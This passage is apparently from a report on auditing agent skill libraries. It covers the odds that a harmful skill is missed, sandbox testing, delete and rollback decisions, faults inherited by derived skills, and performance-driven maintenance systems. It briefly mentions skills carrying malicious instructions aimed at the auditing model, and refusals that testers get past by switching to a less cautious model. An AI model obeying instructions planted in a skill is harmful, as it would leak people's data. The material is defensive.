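This result does not show how the model handles harmful skills that it fails to recognise, because the screen would have left those out. They are the main danger when the auditor and the executing model are the same. The chance that a harmful skill gets past both is

P(both fail) = m × q

where m is the chance that the auditor misses the skill and q is the chance that the executing model carries out a skill the auditor missed. Take the optimistic miss rate of 8% from the labelled sample, and suppose that the executing model carries out 49% of harmful skills. If the two failures were unrelated, about 4% of harmful skills would get past both. If the model carries out every skill that it fails to recognise, the figure is 8%, and the second check adds nothing.

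A shared weakness is plausible, because the model could miss a skill made of routine steps in both roles. Koc and colleagues raise a related concern about their own data. GPT-5.5 wrote nearly all of ClawHub's verdicts, which may agree with SkillSpector partly because both rely on language models. A second auditor from another company would help, as would having a person read the cases where the two auditors disagree.

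Some safety patches could make a model a worse auditor. Unlearning can damage a model's ability to understand text about the subject it was made to forget, and a model with stricter refusals may decline to analyse a skill at all. The operator can flag any skill the model refuses to analyse. The auditing model should have no access to tools while it reads a skill, in case the skill contains malicious instructions aimed at it.

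### Testing doubtful skills and deciding what to do

When a skill's text doesn't make clear what it does, an operator can run it in a sandbox to find out. For `profile-contacts`, the firm could build a mock social network of invented people, only some of whom have agreed to share their details, and log every page the skill opens and every field it copies. The log would show whether the skill skips people who have not agreed.

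Skill authors' declarations are a poor substitute for this test. Pandey and colleagues could read the header fields of 6,061 marketplace skills, and only 770 of those skills listed any tools they could use without asking the user. By their analysis, 59% of those lists understated what the skill could do.

Anthropic's review checklist also recommends running scripts in a sandbox to confirm that their behaviour matches their stated purpose. To identify a harmful skill, the reviewer also has to compare the behaviour with the policy. If the model in the sandbox refuses, the test doesn't show what the skill would do in another model, so reviewers should also run the scripts directly and repeat the test with a model that is less likely to refuse.

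| Decision | When it fits | Example | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | The skill complies with the new policy | Formatting invoices | Whether a later policy change affects it |
| Rewrite | The purpose is acceptable but a step is not | Collecting details only from people who have agreed | Whether agents can still load the old version |
| Restrict | Only some staff have a legitimate use | Testing the company's own passwords | Whether other staff have private copies |
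| Delete | The skill has no permitted use | Collecting strangers' details in bulk | Other copies, backups and derived skills |

Pandey and colleagues' system generally makes a verdict more severe automatically but requires a person to approve any reduction. An operator could likewise block a doubtful skill at once and restore it only after review. This would interrupt some work, but an interruption is easier to undo than a leaked list of phone numbers.

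Rolling back an update can accidentally undo a deletion. Anthropic advises companies to keep a skill's previous version so they can return to it if an update fails. If the firm rewrites `profile-contacts` and the new version breaks, someone may restore the old scraper. To prevent this, the firm would need to mark that version as blocked or remove it from the backups.

### Skills derived from deleted ones

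Deleting a skill may leave its faults in other skills that an agent wrote while using it. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, studied this in an agent that solved 50 command-line tasks over five rounds and wrote new skills after each round. In their notation, the skills from round r follow

S_r ~ π(· | M_{r−1})

where M_{r−1} is the library from the round before and π is the process that writes new skills. Because the old library is an input to π, a mistake in one skill can reappear in later ones that never mention it.

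The agent's success rate rose from 48% with 35 skills to 62% with 105, then fell to 50% with 179. The researchers identified eight faulty skills, but removing them from the final library recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost since the peak. When they also removed everything derived from those eight, the agent recovered 6.7 points. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in Git, a version-control system, had led the agent to write two more, for merging and rebasing code. Both stayed in the library after the first was removed, and the agent kept failing four of seven Git-related test tasks.

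*SkillFlow* (2026) similarly reports that later tasks often inherited the flawed approach of an incorrect skill. But the exact recovery figures in Shang and colleagues' study are weak evidence. With only 50 tasks, the 95% confidence interval around each success rate is about 30 points wide, so chance could explain both recoveries. They also call the damage irreversible, but an operator with backups could restore the 105-skill library, though this would lose every useful skill added since.

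The study measured failed tasks, not safety, but a harmful procedure could spread the same way. After using `profile-contacts` for a month, the firm's agent might write a trade fair invitation skill that includes the same bulk collection step. Deleting `profile-contacts` would leave that step in the new skill. Agents can also rebuild a deleted skill from their notes, so the audit has to cover the notes too.

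To trace skills derived from a deleted one, the operator needs to know what was in the agent's context when it wrote each skill. Shang and colleagues point out that existing libraries don't record this. Their method counts a skill as a descendant if the earlier skill was in context when the agent wrote it, but if an agent always loads its whole library, this would make every later skill a descendant. A more useful record would list the skills whose full instructions the agent opened during the task. Without any record, reviewers can search skills written after the deleted one for shared phrases, code and web addresses, though they could miss a reworded copy.

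A faulty skill is easier to stop before other skills build on it. Shang and colleagues' own system checks each new skill's format, tests whether it lowers performance on separate tasks, and has a model look for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice. It then keeps only skills that improve results in combination. The system reached 72% with 37 skills. An operator could add a policy check when screening new skills.

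### Maintenance tools built for performance

Several systems already clean up skill libraries automatically. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) describes one that merges duplicates, repairs or retires failing skills, and adds missing checks and format converters. With a library of 200 skills, the complete agent solved 79.5% of a set of household tasks, compared with 71.9% without the maintenance step and 70.6% for the best rival. Giving the cleaned library to seven other agents raised their success rates by 0 to 2.9 percentage points. The maintenance needed almost no calls to a language model.

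SkillOps also passes risk from one skill to those that depend on it, using the rule

R_new(s) = (1 − α) R_local(s) + α max R(parents of s)

where R_local is the skill's own risk score and α sets how much of its riskiest parent's score it takes on. With α at 0.5, a skill with a score of 0.1 and a parent with a score of 0.9 would rise to 0.5. An auditor could use the same idea to decide which derived skills to read first. However, the links in SkillOps show which skills need another skill's output, and an auditor would need links showing which skills an agent had copied from. The rule made almost no difference to task success in Song and colleagues' tests.

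Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Library Drift*, retire skills according to their results. Their system logs every use of a skill and calculates

c = (successes − failures) / trials

The system retires a skill once it has at least 100 trials and its score, c, is −0.10 or lower, and it keeps at most 50 skills active. These rules, together with a guide for writing new skills, raised Claude Opus 4.7's success rate on difficult programming problems from 25.8% to 58.4%. When the researchers lowered the minimum to 20 trials and retired any skill with a score of zero or below, the system discarded nearly all of its skills, and the success rate fell by 1.9 points over the run. They tested one model on one benchmark, so other libraries may need different limits.

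Both systems were designed to improve performance, and neither tests whether a skill's purpose is acceptable. If `profile-contacts` filled its spreadsheet correctly in 95 of 100 runs, its score would be 0.90, which would not lead Zhang and colleagues' system to retire it. The records these systems keep could still help an auditor. A log of every run that loaded `profile-contacts` would help the firm find the spreadsheets the skill had produced and identify the people whose details were in them.
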